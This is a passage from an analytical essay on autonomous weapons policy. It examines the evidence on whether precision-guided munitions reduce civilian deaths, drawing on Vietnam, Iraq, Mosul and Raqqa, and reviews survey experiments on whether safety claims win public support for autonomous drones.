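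The outcomes also depended on which states took part. The CCW accepted self-destructing mines in 1996, when no one could have measured how they performed in large numbers and states with the relevant stocks could have blocked a stricter rule. The Ottawa and Oslo negotiators had moved their talks out of the CCW, and they refused most exceptions. Interests influenced even the exception that the Oslo negotiators accepted, since it fitted weapons that participating countries made. But MacKay's open questioning eliminated the proposals whose supporters could not show a benefit to civilians.

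Negotiators on AI weapons could follow the Oslo exception by writing conditions that an outsider can check without trusting a test score. Limits on a weapon's target types, area and duration are more like a limit on the number of submunitions than a promised error rate is, although changing them in software is easier than changing the weight of a shell. An exception for autonomous weapons that make mistakes less than 1% of the time would repeat the M85's difficulties. Testers would need hundreds of trials for each kind of setting, and again after significant software changes, and an enemy would be trying to deceive the weapon in ways the testers had not thought of.

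These four weapons are famous because governments argued over them, so they cannot show how often humanitarian claims about weapons turn out to be true. A different selection, including guided bombs or the guns that defend ships against missiles, would contain improvements that armed forces adopted with little dispute, and some of those may have saved civilians. The roughly tenfold gap between the M85's performance in tests and in Lebanon shows that competent people can test a weapon honestly and still miss such a gap, but not how large the gap would be for a drone.

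Mines and duds do most of their harm after the attack, when search teams can dig them up and count them. An autonomous weapon's worst mistake would be to choose the wrong person. To confirm such a mistake, investigators would have to find out who the dead were and what the sensors had recorded.

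## Precision munitions and civilian deaths: what the measurements show

Defenders of autonomous weapons often cite guided bombs as evidence that better technology spares civilians. Guided bombs allow a fairer test than most weapons discussed in Geneva, because air forces have used laser-guided ones since 1968 and researchers have tried to count the dead after several campaigns. In its 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, the United States called a bridge in Vietnam a "famous case study".

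### The Thanh Hoa bridge

The bridge carried a road and a railway over the Song Ma river, about 70 miles south of Hanoi, and most of the supplies that North Vietnam sent south crossed it. The first American raid, on 3 April 1965, involved 79 aircraft, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of April 7*. Over the next three years, pilots flew about 870 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against the bridge and lost eleven aircraft, according to *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007). *Breaking the Dragon's Jaw* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) gives 871 sorties, and *September LeMay Doctrine Paragon* (LeMay Center, 2024) gives 873. The bridge was still standing when President Johnson halted the bombing in 1968.

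American crews returned in 1972. On 27 April cloud ruled out laser guidance, so they used five television-guided bombs, which closed the bridge to traffic. On 13 May fourteen F-4s dropped 24 laser-guided and 48 unguided bombs and knocked a span off its support. No trains crossed for the rest of the year, but the North Vietnamese soon reopened the bridge to trucks. On 6 October four navy aircraft broke it in half with television-guided and unguided bombs.

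The delegation's simpler summary in Geneva compared hundreds of sorties over seven years with "a handful" of laser-guided bombs, although nobody attacked the bridge for more than three of those years. Guided weapons had also failed there in the 1960s, because the warheads on the Bullpup missile and the early version of the television-guided Walleye were too small. The laser-guided bombs of 1972 weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, whereas pilots in 1965 had mostly dropped 750-pound bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 300 of those 750-pound bombs hit the bridge on 4 April 1965 without bringing it down. That number may be too high, since the Vietnam War Commemoration describes very few direct hits in the raid a day earlier. Still, some of the improvement in 1972 probably came from heavier bombs.

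The case still shows that guided bombs let an air force destroy a target with far fewer aircraft and bombs. Fourteen aircraft did more in one day than 870 sorties had done in three years. Fewer stray bombs probably also spared some people nearby, since a navy official said the surrounding land had come to look "like a valley on the Moon". But these histories record sorties, bombs and American losses, not Vietnamese civilian deaths. One bridge is also weak evidence about civilian deaths across the war. Watts estimates that laser-guided bombs made up no more than a third of one per cent of the eight million tons of munitions that American aircraft dropped in Southeast Asia.

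### Hitting the aim point and choosing it

Air forces measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the bombs land. For F-105 pilots dive-bombing defended targets in North Vietnam, it was about 500 feet. If misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one bomb lands within 50 feet of a particular house is 1 − 0.5^((50/500)²), or about 0.7%. A commander would need about 100 bombs for an even chance of landing at least one that close, and nearly all the others would fall on the neighbourhood. In 1969, 61% of the 1,601 laser-guided bombs that the US Air Force dropped in Southeast Asia hit their targets directly. At that rate, two bombs give an 85% chance of at least one direct hit.

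A laser-guided bomb makes the neighbours much safer if the commander has chosen the right house. If the commander has chosen the wrong one, the bomb will probably kill the family inside, whom a single unguided bomb would probably have missed.

On 13 February 1991, two American laser-guided bombs hit a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad as planned. Planners thought it was a command post, but it was full of sheltering civilians, and more than 400 died. In May 1999, American bombs struck the building in Belgrade that planners had marked as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, but it was the Chinese embassy, and three people died.

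The 2003 invasion of Iraq produced more such mistakes. *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers* (Dudney, 2003) reproduces the American air commander's statistics, which list 50 urgent attacks on Iraqi leaders. Human Rights Watch reported that all 50 failed to kill their targets, and found that the four attacks whose sites it visited had killed 42 civilians. American forces had located many of the leaders through their satellite phones, which could place a person only to within about 100 metres, so accurate bombs destroyed the wrong houses. The statistics also list 102 urgent attacks on weapons of mass destruction. American inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq, although some of these attacks may have hit missile launchers.

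People also die because they are near a target that a commander has correctly identified. In April 1999 an American crew fired a television-guided missile at a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia. A passenger train reached the bridge moments before the missile, and at least ten people died. In Mosul in March 2017, American forces dropped a 500-pound bomb on snipers on a roof. They had chosen the bomb and its delayed fuse to limit the damage. The strike killed at least 105 civilians, according to *Death in the city* (2018) by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. American investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives the Islamic State had placed in the building.

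Guidance therefore prevents many of the deaths caused by weapons that miss. Guidance also helps bystanders if the air force switches to a smaller warhead or chooses a better moment, but it does not protect people whom an officer has mistaken for fighters. Watts wrote in 2007 that the accuracy problem was largely solved for most targets, and that results now depended more on the quality of target information. Accuracy can also be lower than first reported. After the 1991 war, the Pentagon reported that the F-117 stealth aircraft had hit its targets 80% of the time, but auditors for the US Congress put the rate between 41 and 60% (GAO).

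### Four air campaigns

If guided weapons reduce civilian deaths, campaigns that used more of them might be expected to have killed fewer civilians. FFI's *Presisjonsstyrte våpen i de senere års konflikter*, a Norwegian defence study, estimates that guided weapons made up 7 to 8% of the bombs and missiles used against Iraq in 1991, and Air Force Magazine (2000) puts the share at 9%. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon official Paul Kaminski gives a much lower 2%, perhaps because he counted fewer kinds of weapon, and says that the American share passed 90% in Bosnia in 1995, a small campaign. Over Yugoslavia in 1999, NATO used 6,708 guided weapons, according to a briefing from NDIA, an American defence industry association. That was 29% of roughly 23,000 bombs and missiles, although other counts put the share at about 35%. In Iraq in 2003, the share was 68% (19,948 of 29,199).

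The last row of the table covers the American-led Coalition's war against the Islamic State. Airwars estimated that about 95% of the Coalition's air-dropped weapons were guided. *Seeing Through the Rubble* (Boer, Treffers and Woods, 2020) gives the two estimates of deaths. Carl Conetta, an American defence analyst, made the estimate for 2003.

| Campaign | Guided share | Civilian deaths | Basis of the estimate |
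|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1991 | 7–9% | 2,500–3,000 from air attack | Human Rights Watch, from interviews and press reports |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | 29–35% | 489–528 | Human Rights Watch, from 90 incidents, with visits to 42 of the sites |
| Iraq, March–April 2003 | 68% | 3,200–4,300, including ground fighting | Conetta, from press accounts and from hospital and burial records |
| Iraq and Syria, 2014–2020 | about 95% of air-dropped weapons | 8,253–13,132 (Airwars) or at least 1,398 (Coalition) | Airwars, from local reports graded for reliability; Coalition, from its own assessments |

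Civilian deaths did not fall as the guided share of weapons rose, and deaths per weapon increased. NDIA counts 17,162 guided weapons for 1991. At a guided share of 7 to 9%, that implies a total of roughly 190,000 to 245,000 bombs and missiles, or 10 to 16 civilian deaths per thousand weapons. The rate was 21 to 23 in 1999 and 110 to 147 in 2003.

These figures do not show that guided bombs are more dangerous. In 1991 pilots dropped most of their unguided bombs on Iraqi troops in open desert, where there were few civilians. The toll for 2003 includes people killed by artillery, tanks and rifles in towns. Most importantly, destroying a target takes far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones, so counting deaths per weapon makes precise campaigns look worse than they were. Deaths per target destroyed would be a better measure, but nobody has a reliable count of targets for all four wars.

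In 2002, Conetta estimated that American bombing in Afghanistan had killed 1,000 to 1,300 civilians in its first three months, at least twice as many as NATO's bombing had killed in Yugoslavia, although the Americans dropped fewer weapons and a larger share of them were guided. He attributed the difference partly to heavier use of satellite-guided bombs, which were then less accurate than laser-guided ones, and partly to targets in residential areas and intelligence from local allies. If he was right, the effects of target location and local intelligence outweighed the benefit of guiding a larger share of the weapons.

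Some comparisons favour precision weapons. American and allied aircraft dropped perhaps 5,000 bombs and missiles a day against Iraq in 1991, but fewer than 1,000 a day in 2003, although the second war was more ambitious and overthrew the government. Dropping fewer bombs means fewer misses and fewer duds. The improvement over a longer period is clear. One American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed more than 80,000 people, several times the highest estimate for any campaign in the table. But the Americans meant to burn the city, so much of the difference comes from a change in what air forces were willing to do. Guided bombs made it far easier to destroy a factory without destroying the city around it, provided the commander wanted to spare the city.

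### Mosul and Raqqa

Airwars compared the number of bombs, missiles and shells the Coalition fired at Mosul with the number of civilians local sources said it killed. The June figures are calculated from the percentage changes Airwars gives.

| Month, 2017 | Munitions fired | Alleged civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,500 | 1,308 | 24 |
| April | 3,400 | 743 | 22 |
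| May | 3,400 | 740 | 22 |
| June | about 4,100 | about 875 | 21 |
| July | 1,113 | 796 | 72 |

For four months, deaths rose and fell almost exactly with the volume of fire. In July, when the battle had shrunk to the crowded Old City, the rate more than tripled. Airwars suggests that fierce fighting and confusion over who had fired may explain part of the jump. It concludes that bombardment intensity and population density largely determine how many civilians die in a city, and that precision by itself does not reduce the number.

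The data support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. They cover only five months, the deaths are allegations, and heavy fighting would raise the number of both munitions and deaths whatever weapons the Coalition used. A steady rate of 22 deaths per 100 munitions also does not show whether the rate would have been higher, perhaps 60, with unguided bombs.

Airwars compares the Coalition with Russia, whose air force guided only about 5% of its bombs in Syria. By early 2018, Airwars estimated that the Coalition had probably killed between about 6,250 and 9,600 civilians in Iraq and Syria. Local monitors put Russia's toll in Syria alone between 7,000 and 11,000. The totals are close but hard to compare, because Russia and the Syrian government repeatedly bombed hospitals, their aircraft flew over the same places, and nobody outside Russia knows how many bombs it dropped,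 so similar totals could come from very different numbers of strikes.

Raqqa, the Islamic State's capital in Syria, is a less clear test of precision bombing than its reputation suggests. The Coalition fired at least 20,000 munitions at the city between June and October 2017, and a senior adviser to the American chiefs of staff later said that marines alone had fired 30,000 artillery rounds. Most of the shells seem to have been unguided, so the 95% figure, which covers air-dropped weapons, does not describe the whole bombardment.

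Amnesty International and Airwars counted more than 1,600 civilians killed by the Coalition in Raqqa. Amnesty's researchers visited strike sites and interviewed survivors, Airwars compared local reports, and volunteers used satellite pictures to date the destruction of thousands of buildings. The investigators collected more than 1,000 names and confirmed 641 directly. The Coalition counted 178 civilian deaths, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (2022).

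The Pentagon asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, to study the battle. RAND's *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* found no violation of the laws of war and blamed most of the deaths on conditions in the city and poor intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). It also criticised the plan because encircling the city trapped civilians inside, and relying on air strikes kept American casualties low while putting civilians at greater risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties*. RAND found that officers had concentrated on the risk of each strike and largely ignored the cumulative effect on people's livelihoods. Raqqa suffered more structural damage for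 its density than any other Syrian city, and 60 to 80% of it became uninhabitable, which could have happened even if officers had approved every strike correctly.

The ICRC may have had such battles in mind in 2026, when it wrote of the most technologically sophisticated conflicts that "we have not seen better outcomes for civilians". It named no wars, gave no figures and did not say what it was comparing the outcomes with. Raqqa and Mosul fit its description, although they cannot show that less sophisticated weapons would have done less damage. The ICRC's claim and the American one could both be true, because the American claim is usually about a single strike and the ICRC's is about a whole war.

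### Deaths that aircraft cannot see

The Coalition's estimate of civilian deaths for the whole war is at most a sixth of Airwars'. The Coalition had declared 34,676 strikes by September 2020, which works out to one civilian death for every 25 strikes by its own estimate and about one for every four by Airwars' lowest. The claim that precision protected civilians in this war depends heavily on which estimate is more accurate.

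The main difficulty is that people in a besieged city shelter indoors, where aerial cameras cannot see them. On 28 June 2017, a Coalition strike destroyed a building in Raqqa where members of the Aswad family had taken refuge in the basement, and killed eight people, according to Amnesty. A camera overhead would have recorded the building collapsing but not the people in the basement. Airwars (2018), in evidence about Britain's part in the war, described deaths in urban fighting as almost always unobservable from the air. The proportion of British strikes aimed at buildings rose from 32% in eastern Mosul to 63% in Raqqa. The incidents that the Coalition admitted were disproportionately in the open, such as strikes on vehicles, where a video might show a civilian walking into view. The Coalition almost never sent investigators to the sites, even after it controlled the ground.

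For a 2017 New York Times investigation, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 air strike sites in northern Iraq. They examined every strike they could find in their chosen areas, including those nobody had complained about. One strike in five had killed a civilian. By the Coalition's figures, the rate was one in 157, about 31 times lower. The areas had seen heavy fighting, so the journalists' rate may not hold for the whole country, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it.

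### Whether machines could identify people better

The same research contains the best evidence for the American side. If many civilians die because soldiers misidentify who or what they are looking at, better sensors and software might save more lives than more accurate guidance did. The United States made this point briefly in its 2018 paper.

Larry Lewis, an American researcher who has studied the military's records of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, attributes about half of those casualties to misidentification. He argues that AI could help, for instance by recognising a hospital's markings or by warning a crew focused on the aim point that somebody has walked into the target area. A missile that could recognise a train and turn away might have spared the passengers at Grdelica.

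Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, and The New York Times published her analysis in 2021. In the files, the military blamed misidentification for only 4% of the cases in which it accepted that civilians had died. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. According to one file, analysts watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into an Islamic State position in Ramadi before a strike, and a review concluded that the object was a child.

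Better aim cannot prevent civilian deaths caused by misidentification. If Lewis's estimate that misidentification causes half of civilian deaths is right, a bomb that never missed its target and never harmed a bystander would still leave half the deaths. Better identification could prevent those, at least in principle.

It is less clear how much of the problem software could solve. A better image classifier might well have recognised the child in Ramadi. It would not have helped at the Chinese embassy, where planners had the wrong address, and probably not at Amiriyah, where they hit the building they intended to but did not know who slept there. In such cases the error lies in information that no camera on the weapon collects. A classifier trained on past strikes could also learn the analysts' mistakes, because a man they wrongly recorded as a fighter would become a training example of one.

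Longer observation does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Lewis found from classified data that in one year of the war in Afghanistan, drone strikes were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed fighter aircraft. Drone crews could watch a place for hours and were in no danger, two of the advantages Arkin expected from robots. Lewis thought better training could narrow the gap.

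Rules can also reduce deaths without any new technology. In July 2009 the American commander in Afghanistan, Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on houses. The United Nations counted 596 civilians killed that year by international and Afghan government forces, down from 828 the year before, even as the war intensified. In Iraq in December 2016, the United States loosened its rules and let officers further down the chain of command call in strikes. Gopal told Airwars that the number of civilian casualties he and Khan were documenting rose within about two weeks, a change he described as "like night and day". In both countries the aircraft and bombs stayed largely the same.

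### When precision brings more strikes

The total harm from an air campaign is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, or 500 in total. A new weapon cuts that average by 60%, to 0.2. If the army still makes 1,000 strikes, 200 civilians die instead of 500. If it makes 2,500 strikes, 500 die, the same number as before. If it makes 3,000 strikes, 600 die, which is 100 more than in the original campaign with the old weapon.

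If a weapon cuts the harm per strike by a fraction *r*, total harm returns to its original level when the number of strikes is multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*). A 20% cut is cancelled if strikes rise by a quarter, a 50% cut if they double, and a 90% cut only if they rise tenfold. The objection that such weapons lead to more strikes is therefore serious for small improvements and weaker for very large ones.

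This sum assumes the extra strikes are as dangerous as the old ones. They may well be more dangerous, because the attacks a precise weapon newly permits are often ones that commanders used to reject for fear of killing civilians. Suppose the 1,000 original strikes were in open country and now kill 200 civilians. The army adds 600 strikes in towns, which kill an average of 0.5 civilians each even with the better weapon, or 300 in all. The total is back at 500, although strikes have risen by only 60% and every new one could be proportionate and lawful.

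Watts writes that in 1972 laser-guided bombs let American aircraft attack targets in North Vietnam that had been off limits under rules meant to limit civilian casualties. On 10 June they destroyed the generators of the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant without breaching the dam beneath, a raid that nobody would have risked with ordinary bombs. The raid shows that armed forces can be careful when precision lets them attack more targets. In Raqqa the Coalition used air power in place of ground troops, which probably meant many more strikes than a battle with more soldiers would have needed. Airwars suggests that precision may increase total harm by making armed forces overconfident about firing large numbers of explosive weapons into cities. Its data are consistent with that but do not measure this effect.

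The number of bombs may instead fall. When the United States told the GGE that more accurate weapons mean firing fewer of them, it specified "the same military advantage". If commanders have a fixed list of targets, precision reduces the harm. If they keep looking for targets until they run out of time or bombs, they use what they save on each target to strike more targets. The drop in munitions between 1991 and 2003 suggests that the first pattern is at least possible. AI that proposes targets faster, as press accounts describe in Gaza and Iran, could push a war towards the second by removing the limit on how many targets officers can find.

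The extra strikes may save civilians as well. If 300 people die in the new attacks on towns but those attacks destroy launchers that would have killed 400, fewer civilians die across both sides. A shorter war may also spare people from hunger, disease and the enemy's cruelty. A full account would subtract the lives saved from the deaths the strikes cause.

### The missing comparison

Measuring how precision munitions affected civilians would require comparing a war with the same war fought without them. Researchers can only compare different wars, so they cannot separate the effect of the weapons from differences in terrain, enemy, rules and aims. The choice of alternative also matters, since a guided bomb looks humane compared with an unguided one but not compared with a decision not to attack.

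Better records would considerably reduce the uncertainty. For each strike, investigators would need to know the intended target, the evidence for choosing it, the weapon, where it landed, how many civilian deaths the planners expected and how many people actually died. They could then distinguish missed targets from misidentified ones. They would also have to visit a random sample of sites, including some that had drawn no complaints. If 20% of strikes with one weapon killed a civilian and 10% of strikes with another did, about 200 strikes with each weapon would usually be enough to detect the difference. Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 sites without official help, so an army could visit the 400 needed for this comparison.

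Weather offers another way to test the effect of guidance, because laser-guided bombs need clear air. On the second day of the 1991 war, F-117s released 42 of them, and 22 missed because of cloud and haze. On the fortieth day, commanders cancelled every F-117 flight. Researchers with access to the flight records could compare clear and cloudy days in the same week of the same campaign, when little except the available weapons had changed. If crews hit similar targets with unguided bombs on cloudy days, the difference in deaths would show the effect of guidance. If commanders mostly cancelled the attacks, guidance had made those attacks possible, and their share of all attacks would give a first estimate of the rebound.

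Files on rejected targets would help for the same reason. Lawyers and planners sometimes reject a strike because they expect too many civilian deaths, and a later file may show the same target approved after a more precise weapon arrived. Armies hold most of this information and publish very little of it, so Khan had to go to court to get the assessments she used.

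## Experiments on whether safety claims win public support

Most people never see the records that could show whether a weapon spares civilians, so they have to decide how far to believe a government's claim that it does. Their opinions carry some weight in the Geneva negotiations, because the Martens Clause mentions the "dictates of public conscience" and campaigners cite polls as evidence of what those dictates are. Political scientists use survey experiments to test whether safety claims change these opinions. They give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a weapon and compare the answers.

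*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports the newest and broadest of these experiments, which surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, though respondents in China were more supportive overall. The kind of enemy made no significant difference, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. Earlier experiments had mostly used American respondents and often made the targets terrorists, so sceptics could suspect that the choice of enemy had inflated approval.

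### One experiment step by step

In an earlier study, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, three of the same researchers (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka 2023) recruited 999 American adults through an online panel in June 2022, with quotas for gender and party. All participants read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria, and that the force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could send a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot would choose what to hit, or an autonomous one, whose computer program would choose. Either would keep the troops out of danger, but civilians might die if the pilot or program mistook them for insurgents.

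The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. The control group read nothing more. The other four read that data from previous operations had shown a certain risk of misidentifying civilians with each drone. Everyone then chose a drone for the strike. The counts below are calculated from the group sizes and odds ratios in the article.

| What the group read about the risk of misidentifying civilians | People | Chose the autonomous drone |
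|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (control) | 216 | 16 (7%) |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 28 (14%) |
| Equal, and officers would answer for unlawful deaths | 189 | 31 (16%) |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 117 (62%) |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 137 (67%) |

Because participants were assigned to groups at random, each group should contain roughly the same mix of hawks, pacifists and people who dislike robots. The groups read the same story except for one passage. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the passage probably caused the difference.

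In the second and fourth rows, 14% chose the autonomous drone when the risk was equal, and 62% did when the remote-controlled one was modestly riskier. The difference, 48 percentage points, is the estimated effect of that change. If the passage had affected no one's choice, random assignment alone would have produced a gap of more than ten points about once in twenty attempts. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation from random assignment, runs from about 40 to 57 points.

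The article reports the same result as an odds ratio of 10.24. In the equal-risk group, 28 people chose the autonomous drone and 174 did not, which gives odds of 0.16. In the other group, 117 chose it and 71 did not, which gives odds of 1.65, about ten times as high. The share of people who chose the drone was about four and a half times as high, not ten times.

Just reading that the risks were equal doubled the share from 7% to 14%. This suggests that some people assume an autonomous drone is more dangerous unless told otherwise, but the evidence is weaker. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the population, or when they dropped people who had failed a check on the stated risk. Better support comes from a separate sample of 300 Americans who read the control version and then estimated the risks themselves. On average,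 they put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

The 48 points measure the effect of a stated fact, and delegates who engage in strategic framing often don't supply one. The American papers, for instance, mostly said that autonomy "could" reduce harm. The group that read about accountable officers comes closer to testing framing in the narrow sense, because the researchers stressed another consideration without changing the stated risks. That raised the share by under three points, with an interval from about −5 to +10, so the effect may well have been zero. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought that legal accountability for civilian deaths would be harder to establish with an autonomous drone, but those respondents were no less likely to choose it.

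### People who refuse the safer machine

Even in the group shown the largest safety advantage, 67 of 204 people (33%) chose the remote-controlled drone. They may hold a moral rule against letting machines kill, or they may not have believed the safety figures. Raising the advantage from modest to large increased support for the autonomous drone by only five points, with an uncertainty interval from about −5 to +14. Respondents apparently cared which drone was safer, but not very much about the size of the difference.

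Participants gave different reasons for their choices. One wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", but most of those in the control group who preferred the pilot worried about mistakes. A month later, the researchers measured concern for human dignity in 836 of the participants. People with more concern were more likely to have chosen the remote-controlled drone, but the link was not significant in the two groups where the autonomous drone was safer. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a program and by a pilot, although 41% thought killing by a program was less ethical.

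Moral objections are more prominent in opinion polls. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a 2018 survey in which 61% of respondents opposed using autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. A repeat in 2020 gave nearly the same result, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). That time, Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons: 66% said the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might fail technically.

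Technical failure came last in the poll, while the risk of error mattered most in the experiment. The poll recorded the reasons people recognise when they see a list, and few people would decline to endorse a moral objection when doing so has no downside. In the experiment, keeping a human pilot meant more risk to villagers, and many people who sincerely dislike the idea of machines killing may still accept it to reduce that risk. The experiment is also biased, because anybody who answered "neither drone" had to pick one anyway. The 67% therefore includes people who might have preferred no strike. *Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes that if autonomous weapons prove more reliable than human-operated ones, "the public will support them", but a forced choice between two drones can't establish that.

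In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two large American surveys to sort people by whether their view of AI weapons was a moral conviction and whether it concerned the weapons themselves or their results. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A moral conviction can also concern results. Someone who firmly believes that the right policy is the one that leads to the fewest civilian deaths could change sides as the technology improved.

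*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions rejected that use more often, but they were not more hostile to military AI in general. Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support across all six uses. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more supportive, possibly because they wanted their own country to have it before others did. The survey did not vary the descriptions at random, so it cannot show what caused these attitudes.

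Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) provide evidence in *Too brutal for war* that some weapons repel people whatever their results. In January 2023, they showed 1,046 Americans ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian arms factory, with the weapon, chance of success and scale of casualties varying at random. Casualties had the strongest influence on support. But when casualties and the chance of success were the same, people still preferred conventional weapons to cluster munitions, and both to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Given a choice between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a 65% chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time.

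The study did not include autonomous weapons, so it shows only that a category of weapon can acquire such a stigma. Respondents may also have associated the word "nuclear" with harms the scenario did not mention, such as fallout, and the word "autonomous" could have a similar effect. Some people who refused the safer drone in the 2023 study may have been thinking of hacking, or of a future war with thousands of such machines. If campaigners attached a stigma to autonomous weapons, lower error rates would probably persuade fewer people than they did in 2022.

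### Protecting soldiers and matching rivals

People also accept AI weapons for reasons other than civilian safety. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of American adults opposed the weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, pointed out that such surveys asked about them without any context. He ran two experiments with American respondents, repeating a version of Carpenter's question and adding conditions. Support for developing the weapons rose when people read that other countries or armed groups might do so, and people were much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Opposition also weakened when the weapons were more effective than the alternatives.

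Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that all the added conditions favoured the weapons. An experiment that told people only about the advantages was almost bound to find rising support. Horowitz answered in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he aimed to show that opposition depends on context. His results support that claim, but they cannot show where opinion would settle after people had heard both sides. The 2023 study has the same weakness, because no group read that the autonomous drone made more mistakes, though many participants in the control group evidently assumed it did.

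Appeals to rivalry still win public support. A Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed if respondents thought another country was building them. A government can therefore seek public backing by appealing to rivalry, which requires no evidence about civilians. When it also makes a humanitarian argument, it is harder to credit that argument with winning support.

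### When a precise weapon kills civilians

In *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh (2015) argued that promises of precision can also make people less tolerant of civilian deaths, because weapons such as drones raise expectations. Two survey experiments gave results consistent with this. *Public Opinion on the Use of Force* (Wakeman, 2012) describes an early version, an online experiment in which Walsh varied the use of drones, the chance of success and the likelihood of civilian deaths.

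Walsh tested whether civilian deaths reduce support for a strike more when the weapons are supposed to be precise. In an invented example, 60% of people approve of an air strike with ordinary bombs that kills no civilians, and 50% approve if it kills ten. With precise bombs, 65% approve if no civilians die and 45% approve if ten do. Precision therefore raises approval by five points if no civilians die and lowers it by five if ten do. The deaths reduce support by ten points with ordinary bombs and by twenty with precise ones, and the effect Walsh looked for is the ten-point difference between those drops.

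*Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, an earlier experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022), suggests that autonomy further reduces public support when a strike goes wrong. American participants read about a strike that had killed civilians, and the experiment varied how autonomous the weapon was. The more autonomous the weapon, the less they approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it. They blamed the commanders and operators just as much when the weapon was more autonomous, so a government could not expect the public to blame the machine instead.

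Inkstick's *Deep dive do civilian deaths reduce support for the Pentagon* summarises Roblin's doctoral dissertation, which draws on six experiments that described civilian deaths as accidental, foreseeable or intentional. Support was lower when the deaths were foreseeable than when they were accidental, and lowest when they were intentional. Concern for civilians also persisted even when the strike was effective. Publishing an autonomous weapon's error rate may win support beforehand, but the public then knows that the commander expected roughly that many mistakes, which makes the deaths look more foreseeable.

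### Soldiers, officials and diplomats

Soldiers and diplomats may respond differently from the general public. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, which she described on Duck of Minerva, military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than other Americans. Active-duty troops opposed them most of all, even though protecting troops was one of the reasons that had moved Horowitz's respondents. An experiment described in Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* varied nine attributes of military AI, including its purpose, results and oversight, to see what would make American service members willing to work with it. Officers at American war colleges have based their trust in AI for strategic decisions on a combination of technical performance, operational use and oversight, so an accuracy figure alone would probably not win their trust.

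Diplomats differ from both groups because they speak under instructions. A Turkish or American delegate would have to defend the government's position whether or not they privately found an error rate convincing. Public opinion could influence that position indirectly, and Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which politicians changed their views on international questions after seeing poll results. But governments can also ignore it. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 52% of Americans and 54% of Britons opposed using autonomous weapons in war, with fewer than a quarter in favour, and both governments have resisted a treaty. In India, which has also resisted one, 50% supported their use and 37% opposed it. The question was about using the weapons, so the poll doesn't measure support for a treaty in any of these countries.

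Safety claims also face easier conditions in these experiments than in a real debate. Participants in the 2023 study learned the risks from supposed data on previous operations, though no autonomous drone had produced such data, and nobody was there to dispute it. In Geneva, somebody would ask who had run the trials and whether the test range resembled the village, as researchers did with the M85 bomblet. Participants also answered only once, minutes after reading a short story about Nigeria, so they had no time to forget the claim or hear about a strike that went wrong.

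British members of parliament have already taken part in experiments on AI and nuclear threats, so a test with disarmament diplomats is feasible. The test would resemble the negotiations more closely if some participants read only that a weapon "could" spare civilians, others read trial results, and others read those results with an opponent's criticism.

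## Whether safety claims speed adoption: declarations, military programmes and recent wars

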